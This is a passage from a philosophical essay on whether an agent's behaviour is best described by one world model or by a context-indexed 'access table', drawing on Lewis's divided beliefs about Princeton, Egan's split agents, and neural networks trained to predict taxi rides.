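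Realism would be in doubt if two tables were equally systematic and explained equally much, but divided up his behaviour in different ways. It is harder to say what would count against the modelling approach, but if the same table kept turning out best for every purpose, denying that it described something real would begin to look too cautious. The random-walk network comes fairly close to this case, since its record of the taxi's position helps to predict ordinary turns, the effects of editing, and many of the mistakes the network makes late in a ride.

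Under either attitude, a theorist can accept part of the sceptic's conclusion and look for an access table with a model on each row, rather than one world model for the divided agent. No single picture of Princeton guides everything Lewis does there, as the sceptic says, but there can still be a definite answer about which picture guides him on the train.

For the random-walk network, an observer could use one row of the table for the early part of a ride and another for the late part. Both rows would contain the same map, so the observer could replace them with that map and a note of how reliably the network uses it. For the networks trained on shortest routes, the rows might contain a sense of direction and a few familiar streets. A table would be worth using only if its contexts were chosen in advance and it predicted new behaviour better than one model with some random error.

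A table with many unrelated rows would raise doubts about the agent as well as the model. Egan asks how much division is possible before there is no longer a single thinking subject, and imagines a body that one agent controls by day and another by night. Lewis is far from that point, because his two pictures disagree about which way a street and a railway run, while his desires and nearly all his other beliefs stay the same wherever he is.
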